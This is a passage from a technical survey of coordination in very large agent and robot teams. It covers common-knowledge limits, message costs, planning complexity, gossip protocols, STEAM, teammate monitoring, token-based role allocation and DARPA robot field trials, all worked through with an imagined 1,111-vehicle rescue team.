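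Even reliable delivery doesn't create common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either instantly or after exactly one second, and the receiver can't tell which. The sender must wait one second before it knows that the receiver has the message. The receiver must allow for that wait, the sender must allow for the receiver doing so, and each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second. Common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so they never reach it. With a perfectly shared clock, a message marked with its sending time would become common knowledge one second after it was sent. Halpern and Moses argue that timing in practical systems is always somewhat imprecise, so strictly speaking no new fact ever becomes common knowledge in them.

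Common knowledge of a plan is hard to reach because all members of the team would have to enter that state at the same instant. *Common knowledge revisited* describes each agent as having to learn infinitely many new facts, but memory is not the obstacle, because Halpern and Moses show that a single self-referring statement can cover them all: "everyone knows the plan, and everyone knows this statement".

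The theorem applies even to two agents and one fact, so it is not specific to large teams. It rules out a guarantee that all agents share the same picture, but it doesn't limit how many facts one vehicle can hold. Agents can still assume mutual belief and occasionally be wrong. However, Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach the *correct* mutual belief, and that assumption fails over a radio that may lose messages.

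### Agreements that remain possible

Most teams don't need certainty at every depth. Halpern and Moses describe several weaker agreements, each with its own conditions.

| Agreement | What the team needs |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of levels of "everyone knows" | Enough messages that actually arrive |
| Everyone learns the fact within a short window | Guaranteed delivery, with arrival times no further apart than the window |
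| Everyone learns it eventually | Guaranteed delivery, however slow |
| Everyone knows it at a stated time on its own clock | Guaranteed delivery within a known time, and a known limit on how far clocks differ |
| Everyone learns it with high probability | Known odds of losing a message |

The stated-time agreement suits a change of manager. Suppose messages take at most five seconds and no two clocks differ by more than two seconds. An order sent at 14:20:00 can set 14:20:07 as the time when sub-manager 38 takes over district 4. Every vehicle switches when its own clock reaches that time, so the switches happen within two seconds of one another.

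This guarantee no longer holds if the radio may lose messages. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will attack eventually. They can still make coordination highly probable, which may be enough. Suppose each message has a one-in-ten chance of being lost, independently of the others, and the lead vehicle sends an order five times. A given vehicle misses all five copies once in 100,000 orders. Among 1,110 vehicles, the chance that at least one misses the order is about 1.1 per cent, so sending five copies is less reliable for a large team than for a pair.

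Losses are often not independent, since a vehicle behind a ridge may miss all five copies of a message for the same reason. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a worst case in which an adversary can block any messages it likes. It analyses a method devised by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch, in which one agent draws a random number between 1 and R, the number of rounds, and includes it in its messages. Each agent works out how many levels of "everyone knows" it has reached, and acts only if it has received the number and its level is at least as high. Agents disagree only when one agent's level reaches the number and another's does not, which happens with probability at most 1/R.

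Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can guarantee a risk below 1/R after R rounds, closing a small gap that Varghese and Lynch had left. The risk is up to 10 per cent after ten rounds, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes a hundred. The bound assumes that the agents never fail and that the adversary can't see the random number. It is too pessimistic for ordinary radio noise but reasonable for a jammer that can't read the messages.

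Joint intentions can survive in this weaker form. An agent keeps announcing that the goal is finished or impossible until it receives acknowledgements, and the commitment also has an expiry time. Levesque and colleagues mention expiry as a way out when agreement fails. Expiry works because it requires no message. If vehicles 7 and 8 have agreed in advance that their commitment ends at 17:00, both can leave then even if every radio has failed, although any difference between their clocks will affect when each one leaves.

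### Counting messages for 1,111 vehicles

If each of n vehicles sends a separate report to every other, one update takes n × (n − 1) messages. A team of five needs 20 messages, and the rescue team of 1,111 needs 1,233,210. At one update every two minutes, the rescue team's radios would have to carry more than 10,000 messages a second.

A hierarchy needs far fewer messages. Every vehicle except the lead sends one report up and receives one order down, for a total of 2 × 1,110 = 2,220. Doubling the team roughly doubles this total but roughly quadruples the number of direct reports.

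The saving in messages doesn't by itself show that full awareness is impractical. In principle, 2,220 messages could give every vehicle the entire picture. Each manager would bundle all the reports from below into one message, and the lead vehicle would send the complete set back down. The number of messages would stay the same, but each downward message would contain over a thousand reports. A hierarchy keeps its messages short only because managers summarise the reports, which leaves out detail.

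Broadcasting also reduces the number of transmissions. If every vehicle can hear every other, one update needs only 1,111 transmissions. But each vehicle must still process 1,110 reports, so the team as a whole processes 1,233,210, the same number as before.

Whether this is a lot to process depends on what reads it. If each of the 1,111 vehicles broadcasts a 100-byte report every two minutes, the total is less than a kilobyte a second, which is little for a radio and almost nothing for a conventional program. At ten reports a second from each vehicle, the shared channel would have to carry 1.1 megabytes a second.

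For a language-model agent, the main burden is reading the reports. Suppose each report takes 100 text tokens, the units of about a word or less that a language model reads and writes. Each agent would then read 111,000 text tokens per update. With an update every two minutes over a three-hour search, each agent would read about 10 million text tokens and the whole team about 11 billion, nearly all of them about vehicles irrelevant to the reader's own work.

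A hierarchy avoids most of that reading but adds delay at each level. Suppose field vehicles, sub-managers and managers each send a report every two minutes. News of a blocked road can then wait up to two minutes at each of the three levels, so the lead vehicle may learn of it six minutes late. If orders go down at the same intervals, the response can take another six minutes.

Fewer levels would shorten the longest wait for news. With 33 subordinates for each manager instead of ten, 1,123 vehicles need only two levels below the lead, and the wait falls from six minutes to four. But each manager then has 33 reports to read, which increases the risk of a queue like the one at the gatekeeper in the Bath framework. Designers can also have agents pass on urgent news immediately, provided the agents can tell what is urgent. The next section covers simulations that have tested coordination tokens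 and rules for when to communicate.

### Planning from partial observations

A team whose agents each have only a partial view still needs a plan for what each agent should do. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, analyse how hard it is to find the best possible plan. In their model, the world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action, and the actions together determine the team's reward and the odds of each next state. A plan tells each agent what to do after every possible sequence of its own observations. The problem is to decide whether any plan earns at least a given expected reward over a fixed number of steps.

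The number of possible plans grows extremely fast. For example, suppose two agents each have two possible observations and two possible actions. Over five steps, with the first choice made before any observation, each agent needs an instruction for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 histories. Each agent therefore has 2³¹, or about two billion, possible plans, and the pair has about 4.6 billion billion combinations.

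Bernstein and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one. This means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, that is, in time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. By contrast, a single agent that sees the whole state can plan optimally in polynomial time. For three or more agents, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the state.

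The proof connects the planning problem to a puzzle about covering an enormous grid with tiles, where only certain tiles may lie side by side. Each of two agents sees one randomly chosen position and must name a tile for it without knowing which position the other has seen. The agents avoid any penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Planning is difficult because each agent needs an answer ready for every position, and all those answers must fit together.

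The theorem limits the search for an exact optimum in the worst case. It doesn't imply that a team will perform badly or determine how hard it is to find a good plan for a particular rescue. It already holds for two agents, so it doesn't depend on the team being large. It concerns finding a plan, which a powerful computer can do in advance. Carrying out the plan may take each vehicle very little computation.

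Approximate methods are widely used. Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026), in *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, describe a common approach in which software learns with access to the whole state, and each agent then acts only on its local observations. They report that such methods perform strongly in practice, though this does not guarantee that they will do so for a team of a thousand. For the rescue team, the theorem is a reason to give up on provably optimal plans and to divide the work so that most vehicles' choices hardly affect one another.

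### Gossip and short lists of names

Spreading one piece of news to everyone is much easier than giving everyone the whole picture. In the simplest form of gossip, each agent that has the news passes it to one randomly chosen agent per round. At first nearly every call reaches an uninformed agent, so the number of informed agents doubles each round, and this phase takes about log₂ n rounds in a team of n agents. Near the end almost everyone is calling, and each uninformed agent has about a 1/e, or 37 per cent, chance of receiving no call in a round. The number of uninformed agents therefore shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size each round, which adds about ln n rounds.

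*Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) proves that gossip reaches a whole team of n vehicles in an expected log₂ n + ln n rounds, to within an amount that does not grow with n. Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser (2020), in *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph*, show that for large teams this extra amount varies by only about 0.0002. For a rescue team of 1,111 vehicles, log₂ n is 10.1 and ln n is 7.0, so news takes about 17 rounds to reach everyone. If a round takes two seconds, that is a little over half a minute, with no manager distributing the news.

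The drawback is repetition, with up to 18,887 calls over seventeen rounds, although the actual number is lower because only a few vehicles call in the early rounds. *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010) gives the theoretical best as log₂ n rounds, rounded up, and n − 1 calls, which here means 11 rounds and 1,110 calls. The extra calls add robustness, so losing a few messages or vehicles seldom stops the news from spreading.

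These results assume that any vehicle can call any other and that calls happen in regular rounds. In a valley with ridges, news spreads more slowly and may not get through at all. The results also cover only a single item of news. Full awareness would need 1,111 items, one from each vehicle, and a new set whenever the situation changed. Gossip also doesn't create common knowledge, because a vehicle that has received the news can't be certain that every other vehicle has.

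To call a random member, a vehicle also needs a list of members to choose from. SWIM, a widely used protocol for keeping such lists current, has each member check one other member, chosen at random, in every period. If that member doesn't answer, the checker asks a few others to try before it reports a failure, much as sub-manager 37 checked with its contacts when manager 4 stopped responding. In a large team, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one member checks a given failed vehicle in any one period. Some member therefore notices the failure after about 1.6 periods on average, whatever the size of the team, and each member sends only about one routine check per period. The check messages also carry news of failures.

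SWIM members keep a full list of names, which takes little memory. In SCAMP, another membership protocol, each member keeps only a partial list, whose length grows with the logarithm of the team's size. Short lists can be enough to spread news through the whole team. If each vehicle in the rescue team has ten names picked at random and passes any news to all ten, a vehicle misses the news mainly if it is on nobody's list. The chance that any such vehicle exists is only about one in twenty, and adding a few names to each list reduces it further.

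Sub-manager 37's record of 13 names is about as long, but nearly all of those names are close to it in the hierarchy. That suits daily work, but random names are better for keeping the team connected when managers fail. A designer could add two or three random names to every vehicle's record with very little overhead. Neither kind of list records who has a spare battery or a thermal camera, so the "meta-SA" described in the frigate study requires more information than these lists contain.

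### A shared record that holds everything

The strongest objection is that agents don't need to send one another anything, because a database could hold the state of all 1,111 vehicles and any agent could look up what it needed. Theory gives this objection some support. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors share a memory and their knowledge is based on its contents, the levels of knowledge collapse into one, so whatever is in the memory is common knowledge.

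That condition rarely holds for vehicles. They reach the record by radio and act on what they last read, so each has its own copy and can't be sure what the others have read since. If a request or a reply can be lost, the vehicles face the generals' problem again.

Halpern and Moses define knowledge so that an agent can know something without being aware of it or doing any computation to obtain it. This strengthens their impossibility results, because knowledge that is unattainable under so loose a definition is also unattainable for real agents. The positive results about shared memory are weaker under this definition, since a shared record can contain everything even if no agent has read the relevant entry.

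The team's state is easy to store, at about 111 kilobytes in the earlier estimate, but harder to read and understand. To read all of it, each language-model agent in the example above must process 111,000 text tokens at every update. Understanding it requires finding which entries affect one another, and 1,111 vehicles form 616,605 pairs. Software can find known kinds of conflict without comparing every pair, for instance by sorting vehicles by the charging point they are heading for, but conflicts that nobody anticipated are harder to find. Agents may also fail to use information that is available to them. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that teams of language-model agents succeeded 19.9 percentage points less often when they had to find the decisive facts in source material than when they received them directly.

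The record also has to stay current. Suppose changes occur at random and independently, at an average rate of r per second across all the entries an agent is following, and that every entry is d seconds old. The chance that nothing has changed since is then

e^(−r × d)

The table applies this to invented but plausible rates for the rescue team. Each field vehicle changes goals once an hour, and its battery reading moves into a new band every ten minutes.

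| What the agent follows | Changes per hour | All current if 1 second old | All current if 2 minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs whom, whole team | 2 | More than 99.9% | 94% |
| Goals of 10 field vehicles | 10 | 99.7% | 72% |
| Goals of 1,000 field vehicles | 1,000 | 76% | Practically never |
| Battery bands of 10 field vehicles | 60 | 98% | 14% |
| Battery bands of 1,000 field vehicles | 6,000 | 19% | Practically never |

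Whether the Bath researchers are right that no single actor can maintain awareness of all the group's goals therefore depends on how often the goals change and how old the actor's data is. They are right for this team when reports arrive every two minutes. If every change reached the agent within a second, it would know all 1,000 goals correctly about three-quarters of the time. Full awareness is realistic for a few vehicles with fast links and, even in a large team, for facts that seldom change.

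The three lists from the requirements analysis need to be handled differently. Every vehicle could carry the whole chain of command, which would help it find a new route when its manager fails. Goals are best kept within a district or block, where there are few enough to follow. Reserves change too fast for any general picture to stay current, so a vehicle should check the stock and enter its claim when it needs a battery. A shared database, like those used in some runs with about a thousand agents, suits this well because each agent can read only the few entries that concern it.

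## Simulations of software-agent teams with hundreds of members

An agent that shares a joint intention must tell its teammates when it discovers that their goal has been achieved or is impossible. If a thousand agents broadcast every such discovery to the whole team, most of the messages would reach agents that already had the information or did not need it. Since the 1990s, researchers have used simulations to find out how much of this communication a team can omit, and how few teammates each agent can monitor, without the team starting to fail.

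### When a message is worth sending

Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, describes STEAM, a program that controlled teams of simulated helicopter pilots in virtual military exercises. A STEAM agent that learns of something that ends a team goal announces it only if

τ × Cmt > Cc

Here τ (tau) is the probability that the fact is not yet common knowledge in the team, Cmt is the cost of the resulting miscoordination, and Cc is the cost of the message. Ending the goal properly is worth B to the team. If the agent sends the message, the team gets B − Cc. If it stays silent, the team gets B when everyone already knew and B − Cmt when someone didn't, an average of B − τ × Cmt. The agent picks the option with the larger expected value.

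The numbers in this example are invented, because Tambe's agents used only the values low, medium and high. Suppose sending a message carries a penalty of 2. Field vehicle 7 finishes a strip of ground in full view of its neighbours, so τ is only 0.1, and the penalty if a neighbour doesn't know is 10. The expected loss from not sending a message is 1, which is less than 2, so vehicle 7 doesn't send one. Then it finds that the road to the depot has collapsed. The neighbours can probably see this too, so τ is still 0.1, but the penalty if a vehicle drove into the hole would be 500. The expected loss is now 50, so vehicle 7 sends the message. In good visibility, the helicopter pilots likewise reported enemy tanks but not passing a waypoint.

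Sometimes the agent isn't sure that what it has seen ends the goal at all. STEAM then uses a longer test:

δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn

where δ (delta) is the probability that the event really does end the goal, and Cn is the nuisance of stopping everyone for nothing. If vehicle 7 sees a cracked bridge that has a 20 per cent chance of being impassable, and τ is 0.9, Cmt is 500 and Cn is 150, the left side is 90 and the right side is 122. Vehicle 7 shouldn't tell the others to give up the route. Saying nothing about a cracked bridge seems unwise, though, and STEAM has a milder message for such cases, which reports a threat to the goal without ending it and so causes no nuisance.

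*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) notes that an earlier program by Nick Jennings had each agent announce that a joint goal was achieved as soon as it believed so. To test selective communication, Tambe ran three versions of a four-pilot team under six sets of conditions. The "cautious" team always sent the message, the "reckless" team sent it only when the penalty for silence was high, and the "balanced" team followed the rule. The balanced team completed its mission every time. When visibility was poor, its pilots started reporting waypoints because they could no longer assume that the others had seen them. The cautious team also succeeded, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, its simulation could no longer keep up with real time, but this was a limit on computing rather than radio, since all the pilots shared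 one workstation.

The reckless team got stuck on its way to the battle. One pilot withheld a message because the penalty was only medium, although its teammates very probably did not have the information. In a different mission, escorting transport aircraft, the reckless team did well with one or two messages. This lasted until Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late, which shows that a team that communicates very little can look efficient as long as everything goes to plan.

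Tambe's largest team had 16 agents, and τ is less useful in a much larger one. Suppose each teammate independently has a 99 per cent chance of already knowing some fact. The chance that at least one teammate lacks it is about 10 per cent in a group of ten, but it is practically 100 per cent in a group of 1,110, even though only about 11 vehicles would be uninformed. Agents following the rule would therefore announce facts that concern the whole team nearly every time, unless the designer makes the penalty depend on how many vehicles are uninformed. STEAM eases the problem by sending each message only to the sub-team whose goal it affects.

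STEAM agents also store a small amount of information about how roles fit together, such as whether a goal needs every role or any one of several, and whether one role depends on another, as when a whole formation follows the lead helicopter. They can use this information without tracking their teammates' detailed plans. If the lead helicopter crashes, the others can infer that the formation has failed. They then look for a member with the right abilities and no critical commitments elsewhere, and the member that takes over announces the change and drops its old role. The rescue team could use a similar procedure to replace manager 4.

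### Watching a few teammates

A pilot that hears nothing can't tell whether all is well or a radio has failed. In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, Kaminka and Tambe (2000) collected dozens of failure reports from simulated helicopters and from robot soccer players in the simulation league of RoboCup, an international competition. In every case, the agents involved didn't notice that anything was wrong, because each took the lack of messages to mean that the others were still working with it.

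In one case, three helicopters were supposed to fly to a waypoint, where two attackers would land while a scout flew on to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, so the attacker missed the waypoint and flew on beside the scout. People watching the screen didn't know the cause, but they quickly saw the mistake because one attacker had landed and the other hadn't. Kaminka and Tambe wanted the agents to notice such mistakes too, by inferring one another's plans from what they could see.

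The same behaviour can fit two plans. The scout flies forward whether or not it has noticed the waypoint, so an attacker learns little by watching it. A lone monitor that assumes teammates agree whenever that is possible raises only genuine alarms but misses some failures. If it instead assumes that they disagree whenever that is possible, it catches every failure but also raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe prove that no fixed rule based only on how well the guessed plans agree can avoid both errors. They also examine all eight combinations of working and failed sensors in the waypoint case. The helicopters disagree in six of these and agree in the other two.

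| Who watches | Assumption in doubtful cases | Disagreements caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | Teammates agree | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| One attacker | Teammates disagree | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| The scout | Teammates agree | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

The scout does better because attackers land if they have noticed the waypoint and fly if they haven't, which makes their behaviour easy to interpret. Kaminka and Tambe call an agent a "key agent" for two plans if its behaviour under one can never be mistaken for its behaviour under the other. If every pair of team plans has at least one key agent, and all members watch all the key agents, at least one member will notice each disagreement and nobody will raise a false alarm. The proof assumes that each watcher's list of possible explanations always includes the true one.

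Even this requires too much watching in a large team. Kaminka and Bowling (2002), in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents*, prove that an ordinary member needs to watch only one key agent for each pair of plans that involves its own, as long as the key agents all watch one another. Receiving a radio report counts as watching, so an agent can make itself a key agent by announcing what it is doing. If the rescue team's lead vehicle and ten managers did this, a rule that everyone must watch all eleven would require 12,210 watching links. The weaker condition would require 1,210, of which 1,100 are from vehicles that each watch one manager or the lead.

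The theoretical saving is large but harder to achieve in practice. Kaminka and Bowling reconstructed who could see whom in thousands of moments from simulated soccer games. The players met the condition by sight alone in only about 5 per cent of these moments, because each player could typically see just two or three key agents. Kaminka and Bowling suspected that a much weaker condition might be enough and would cover over 70 per cent of the moments, but they had no proof. So even an eleven-member team with limited vision needs some communication to be sure of catching every disagreement.

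YOYO is a fast program for detecting disagreements. An ordinary monitor has to consider combinations of guesses about each agent, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. YOYO represents only the situations in which all the agents agree, and reports a disagreement when none of them fits. It could check 3,000 simulated agents in under half a second, while the older program took between 400 and 650 seconds. However, YOYO can't identify which agents disagree, so a manager that received its alarm would still have to ask the agents.

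### A network of associates

The methods described so far help an agent coordinate with teammates it already works with, but they don't help vehicle 7 find a thermal camera among the 1,100 vehicles outside its sub-group. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh addressed this problem in *Scaling Teamwork to Very Large Teams* (Scerri, Xu and colleagues, 2004). Their design uses sub-teams that change as the work changes and a sparse network for passing information between them. They demonstrated it with teams at least ten times larger than any in earlier publications.

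Sub-teams in this design form to carry out plans. In an example from the group's later work, a fire alarm and smoke at the same place trigger a plan with three roles: driving the truck, fighting the fire and searching for victims. The agents that take these roles work together until the plan ends, then join other sub-teams. The design needs no permanent blocks or districts, which suits a team whose tasks turn up in unpredictable places, but an agent's closest teammates keep changing.

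The network, by contrast, stays fixed. Each agent can pass things only to its few associates, about four on average in the main experiments. The network is a "small world", which means that a short chain of links connects any two agents. If every agent had four associates and no two routes overlapped, an agent could reach 1,456 others within six steps. Real routes overlap, so the chains in a team of 1,111 would be somewhat longer.

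Each agent may contact only the same four neighbours, so that it can learn what each of them is good for and, through them, something about the rest of the team. This restriction adds a few steps but improves the guess made at each step.

### One token's route

In *An Integrated Token-Based Algorithm for Scalable Coordination*, Xu, Scerri and colleagues (2005) put everything the team has to share into coordination tokens. A token can carry a piece of information, a role for an agent to take on, or the right to use a resource. It also carries a record of the agents it has passed through and, for roles and resources, a threshold. Only the agent holding a token may act on it.

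This simply solves the problem of the ten vehicles and three spare batteries. Three tokens circulate in block 37, one for each battery, and a vehicle sets off only if it holds a token, so no vehicle has to count the stock or other vehicles' claims. A vehicle keeps a battery only if its need exceeds the threshold, which rises slowly while the vehicle holds the token and drops when the token moves on. A vehicle with a mild need therefore eventually has to give up the battery, and an unwanted battery becomes easier to claim as its token is passed on.

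Suppose a field vehicle receives a role token for searching a collapsed school with a thermal camera. It has no such camera, so it has to route the token to one of five associates, a to e. For each associate, it keeps a current estimate of the chance that this associate is the best choice. It then adjusts these estimates using tokens it has received before.

| Associate | Estimate before | Evidence from tokens | After multiplying | Estimate after |
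|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 | None | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| b | 0.40 | News about the school came from this direction (× 1.2) | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| c | 0.20 | A similar role came from this direction (× 0.4) | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| d | 0.20 | None | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| e | 0.10 | This same token has just come from here | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The numbers come from Xu and colleagues' example, with a rescue story added. The multiplied figures add up to 0.86, and dividing each by 0.86 makes them add up to 1 again. The vehicle sends the token to b. If b can't do the job either, it lowers the threshold, adds itself to the token's record and makes its own estimate. This continues until some vehicle accepts or the token reaches its step limit.

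The direction of each adjustment depends on the kind of token. Information about the school suggests that vehicles in the direction it came from are working near the school and may want related tokens. A role token suggests that the vehicles there are less likely to want related tokens, because it is passed on only after they turn it down. For a resource token, the adjustment depends on the threshold. A raised threshold suggests that a vehicle there has been using the resource, while a lowered one suggests that none wanted it.

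Those five numbers are a crude version of the "meta-SA" in the frigate study. The vehicle can estimate which way to send a request for a thermal camera without identifying which teammate has one, and it bases that estimate on messages it had to handle anyway.

Xu (2007), in *Token-Based Approach for Scalable Team Coordination*, found that a small rise in the chance of passing a token the right way greatly improves efficiency. A simplified case shows why. In a long line of vehicles, a token is five places from its destination, and each holder passes it the right way with probability p and the wrong way otherwise. The token needs 5 ÷ (2p − 1) steps on average to arrive, so raising p from 0.55 to 0.60 halves the average from 50 steps to 25.

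To test the whole design, Xu and colleagues simulated 400 drones searching a hostile area. The drones picked up 200 pieces of information and had 50 possible plans. Each plan had four preconditions and four roles, and earned the team ten points if all four drones did their part. The airspace was divided into 50 regions, each open to no more than three drones at once, so 150 tokens represented the right to fly in them. Over a hundred trials, teams that learned from all three kinds of token earned almost twice the reward of teams that passed tokens at random. Learning from only one kind also helped, but less. Information about plans was most useful early in a run, and role tokens were most useful later.

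The teams with better routing also sent fewer messages for the same reward. As the researchers varied the team size from 200 to 800 drones, messages per drone stayed roughly level. Each drone in a team of 800 with learned routing sent fewer messages than each drone in a team of 200 with random routing. If every drone had reported directly to all the others, the messages each one sent would have grown fourfold.

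Level message counts are the best evidence in this line of work that a large team can manage on small local views. However, these trials compared the method with random passing, and a designer choosing a system would also want a comparison with a well-built hierarchy or an auction. The estimates also depend on a measure of how similar two tokens are, which designers had to supply. Similarity is easy to judge when both tokens mention Pittsburgh, but less obvious when one is a request for a thermal camera and the other is a report of smoke.

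Xu, Sycara and Scerri (2004), in *Information Sharing in Large Scale Teams*, tried several network shapes and got the best performance from a scale-free network, in which a few agents have very many links and most have few. These hubs shorten routes, but they can become bottlenecks in the same way as gatekeepers.

### Giving out roles without a list of candidates

*Token Approach for Role Allocation in Extreme Teams* (Scerri, Farinelli and colleagues, 2004) describes LA-DCOP, an algorithm that assigned roles in fully distributed teams of up to 200 members without a central manager that knew what every agent could do. Each role travels as a token that specifies a minimum level of ability. An agent that meets the minimum and has room for the work can take the role, and otherwise passes the token on. The researchers report that the method compares favourably with earlier ones.

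The result depends heavily on the minimum ability a vehicle needs to take the token. Suppose ability at some task is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the token moves to vehicles at random. With a minimum of 0.9, the token visits ten vehicles on average before one qualifies, and the vehicle that takes it has an average ability of 0.95. With a minimum of 0.5, it visits two on average, but the average ability of the taker drops to 0.75. To choose a good minimum, the team needs a rough idea of how abilities are distributed, and LA-DCOP uses probabilistic information of this kind. This is far less information than a list of each vehicle's abilities, and it seldom changes, so every vehicle could store it.

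A simple minimum for accepting tasks works badly when the tasks are scattered over a map. A vehicle able to search either of two buildings may still be a poor choice to search both if they are far apart. In *Allocating Spatially Distributed Tasks in Large, Dynamic Robot Teams*, Okamoto, Brooks and colleagues (2011) gave LA-DCOP new acceptance rules that take account of the tasks a robot has already accepted, and these did far better than the plain version. They also found a way for robots to adjust how selectively they accept tasks based on the available bandwidth, using only local knowledge.

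*Techniques and Directions for Building Very Large Agent Teams* (Scerri, Giampapa and Sycara, 2005) reports complete teams of hundreds of cooperating agents, and tests of only specific behaviours among tens of thousands. A test of one behaviour can show that role tokens reach agents that will accept them among 10,000 agents, but not that the right to a piece of airspace reaches the same agent before the role expires. This limit matters because the drone trials suggest that much of the benefit comes from using the different kinds of token together.

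### Keeping a shared belief up to date

Random passing was the weaker method in the drone trials, but it can work fairly well for sharing plain information. *Analyzing the performance of randomized information sharing* (Velagapudi, Prokopyev and colleagues, 2009) compared it with a globally optimal method in small-world, scale-free and random networks. In certain systems, agents that forwarded information to random neighbours did almost half as well as the optimum. These agents need no knowledge of which teammates want what information, so in those systems even perfect knowledge would only slightly more than double the result.

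A little knowledge may be enough to get part of that gain. In *Maintaining shared belief in a large multiagent team* (2007), the same four researchers found that some easily obtained statistics about the team dramatically improved belief sharing. In *A Token-Based Approach to Sharing Beliefs in a Large Multiagent Team* (2008), they had travelling tokens collect estimates of how useful a given type of information was to each region of the network, which helped agents decide where to send a token and when to stop. *Analyzing the Theoretical Performance of Information Sharing* (Scerri, Velagapudi and Sycara, 2010) tested harder conditions, with noisy sensors and situations that changed over time. Random passing was still broadly effective, though in some situations it fell further behind the optimum.

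Agents that share beliefs influence one another, which can make the team's behaviour hard to predict from any one member. Glinton, Scerri and colleagues (2007), in *An Analysis and Design Methodology for Belief Sharing in Large Groups*, analysed very large teams with the mathematics that physicists use for large numbers of particles. Their model includes a setting called the system temperature, after the quantity that governs how disordered a physical system is. At one critical value, the team switches abruptly between having beliefs that differ little and beliefs that differ a lot.

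The researchers also found the best balance between the number of messages and the amount of disagreement at the critical value, and they built an algorithm in which each agent uses the temperature to make its own decisions. Running a team at this setting is risky because it is right beside the point where agreement collapses, so a designer who isn't sure of the temperature would be wise to allow some extra messages.

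The problem is harder when the truth changes. In *Dynamic Facts in Large Team Information Sharing*, Eck and Soh (2013) simulated teams of 1,000 agents that had to work out whether a single statement was true. Only 50 agents had sensors, which were right just 55 per cent of the time. The other 950 relied on what their neighbours told them. Each agent had eight neighbours on average and passed on an opinion only once it was fairly confident. The statement started out true and flipped every 1,000 time steps.

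At medium levels of trust in their neighbours, many agents correctly came to believe that the statement was true, but they went on believing it after it became false. Eck and Soh call this "institutional memory". Each time the statement was false, fewer than 17 per cent of the agents ever came to the correct belief. The researchers tested ten levels of trust with a hundred random teams, and none of the levels solved the problem. The highest levels looked slightly better, but only because more agents had been wrong from the start and the change happened to make them right.

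They suspect that too little information flows through the team. Agents that are already confident have no new opinion to pass on, so they communicate little just when the team needs to learn of a change. Simple arithmetic suggests a second cause. An agent that takes one sensor reading per time step and weights all readings equally will, after 1,000 readings at 55 per cent accuracy, have about 550 in favour of "true" and 450 against. Once the statement becomes false, that lead of 100 shrinks by an average of only one for every ten new readings. The agent therefore needs another 1,000 readings to become undecided, and by then the statement is about to become true again.

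The obvious remedy is forgetting, and Eck and Soh were working on two forms of it: agents could detect a change together and reset their beliefs, or each agent's belief could fade with the time since its last update. Either way, agents that forget faster recover sooner after a change but are less accurate while the fact is stable. If the imaginary agent follows the majority of its last 101 readings, it recovers about 50 readings after a change, but it is right only about 84 per cent of the time while the fact is stable. With 1,001 readings, it is right over 99.9 per cent of the time but needs about 500 readings to recover. The right length of memory depends on how often the fact changes, which the team may not know either.

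The rescue team has an advantage because most of what its vehicles report is fairly reliable. A vehicle can measure its own battery fairly accurately, so its neighbours can accept the newest report if it is timestamped. Other facts, such as whether a slope is about to give way, are harder to establish because no vehicle can observe them well alone. A vehicle has to combine many doubtful readings to estimate the state of the slope, and the combined estimate is slow to change.

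### Problems that the simulated teams avoided

Kaminka and Tambe based their reports on simulated helicopters that failed in ways nobody had planned. Military pilots also judged STEAM's teams favourably in about ten exercises, a more independent check than most simulations get. The evidence for teams of hundreds of agents is weaker. The drone trials used a fixed logical network, in which a token took one time step to cross each link between associates. Real drones move, and an associate that flies behind a ridge may be unreachable for as long as the token is useful.

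Lost tokens are a bigger worry, because the scheme relies on there being exactly one of each. If vehicle 7 sends on the token for a spare battery and hears no acknowledgement, it cannot tell whether the token arrived (the two generals' problem). Resending the token may give two vehicles a claim to the same battery, while not resending it may leave the battery unclaimed. Tokens could expire, like claims in a shared record, but the reward figures from the drone trials are little guide to how a team would perform with such losses.

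Designers also had to supply much by hand, including the costs in STEAM's rule, the list of team plans for the monitors and the similarity measure for tokens. Language-model agents could take over some of this work. An agent that can read a request for a thermal camera and a report of smoke can judge for itself whether the two are related, even in cases no designer foresaw. Each judgement would use text tokens, so low message counts like those in the drone trials would no longer mean that coordination took little computation.

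## Field trials with teams of robots

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two large series of field trials with robot teams. In OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), fleets of a hundred or more small drones and ground robots searched mock towns on army training grounds. In the Subterranean Challenge, much smaller teams of walking, wheeled and flying robots explored underground and often lost radio contact. Both are closer to the earthquake search than a simulation is, but people did much of the work that the 1,111 rescue vehicles would have to do themselves.

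### One commander and one dispatcher

The final OFFSET exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a training town of about 45 buildings. Two teams took part, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, report that the Raytheon-led fleet had 44 ground robots and 139 drones, the most expensive of which cost about $3,900. The vehicles had to find printed tags that stood for hostile fighters, bombs and intelligence. Some tags came with a radio beacon that could disable any vehicle that got too close.

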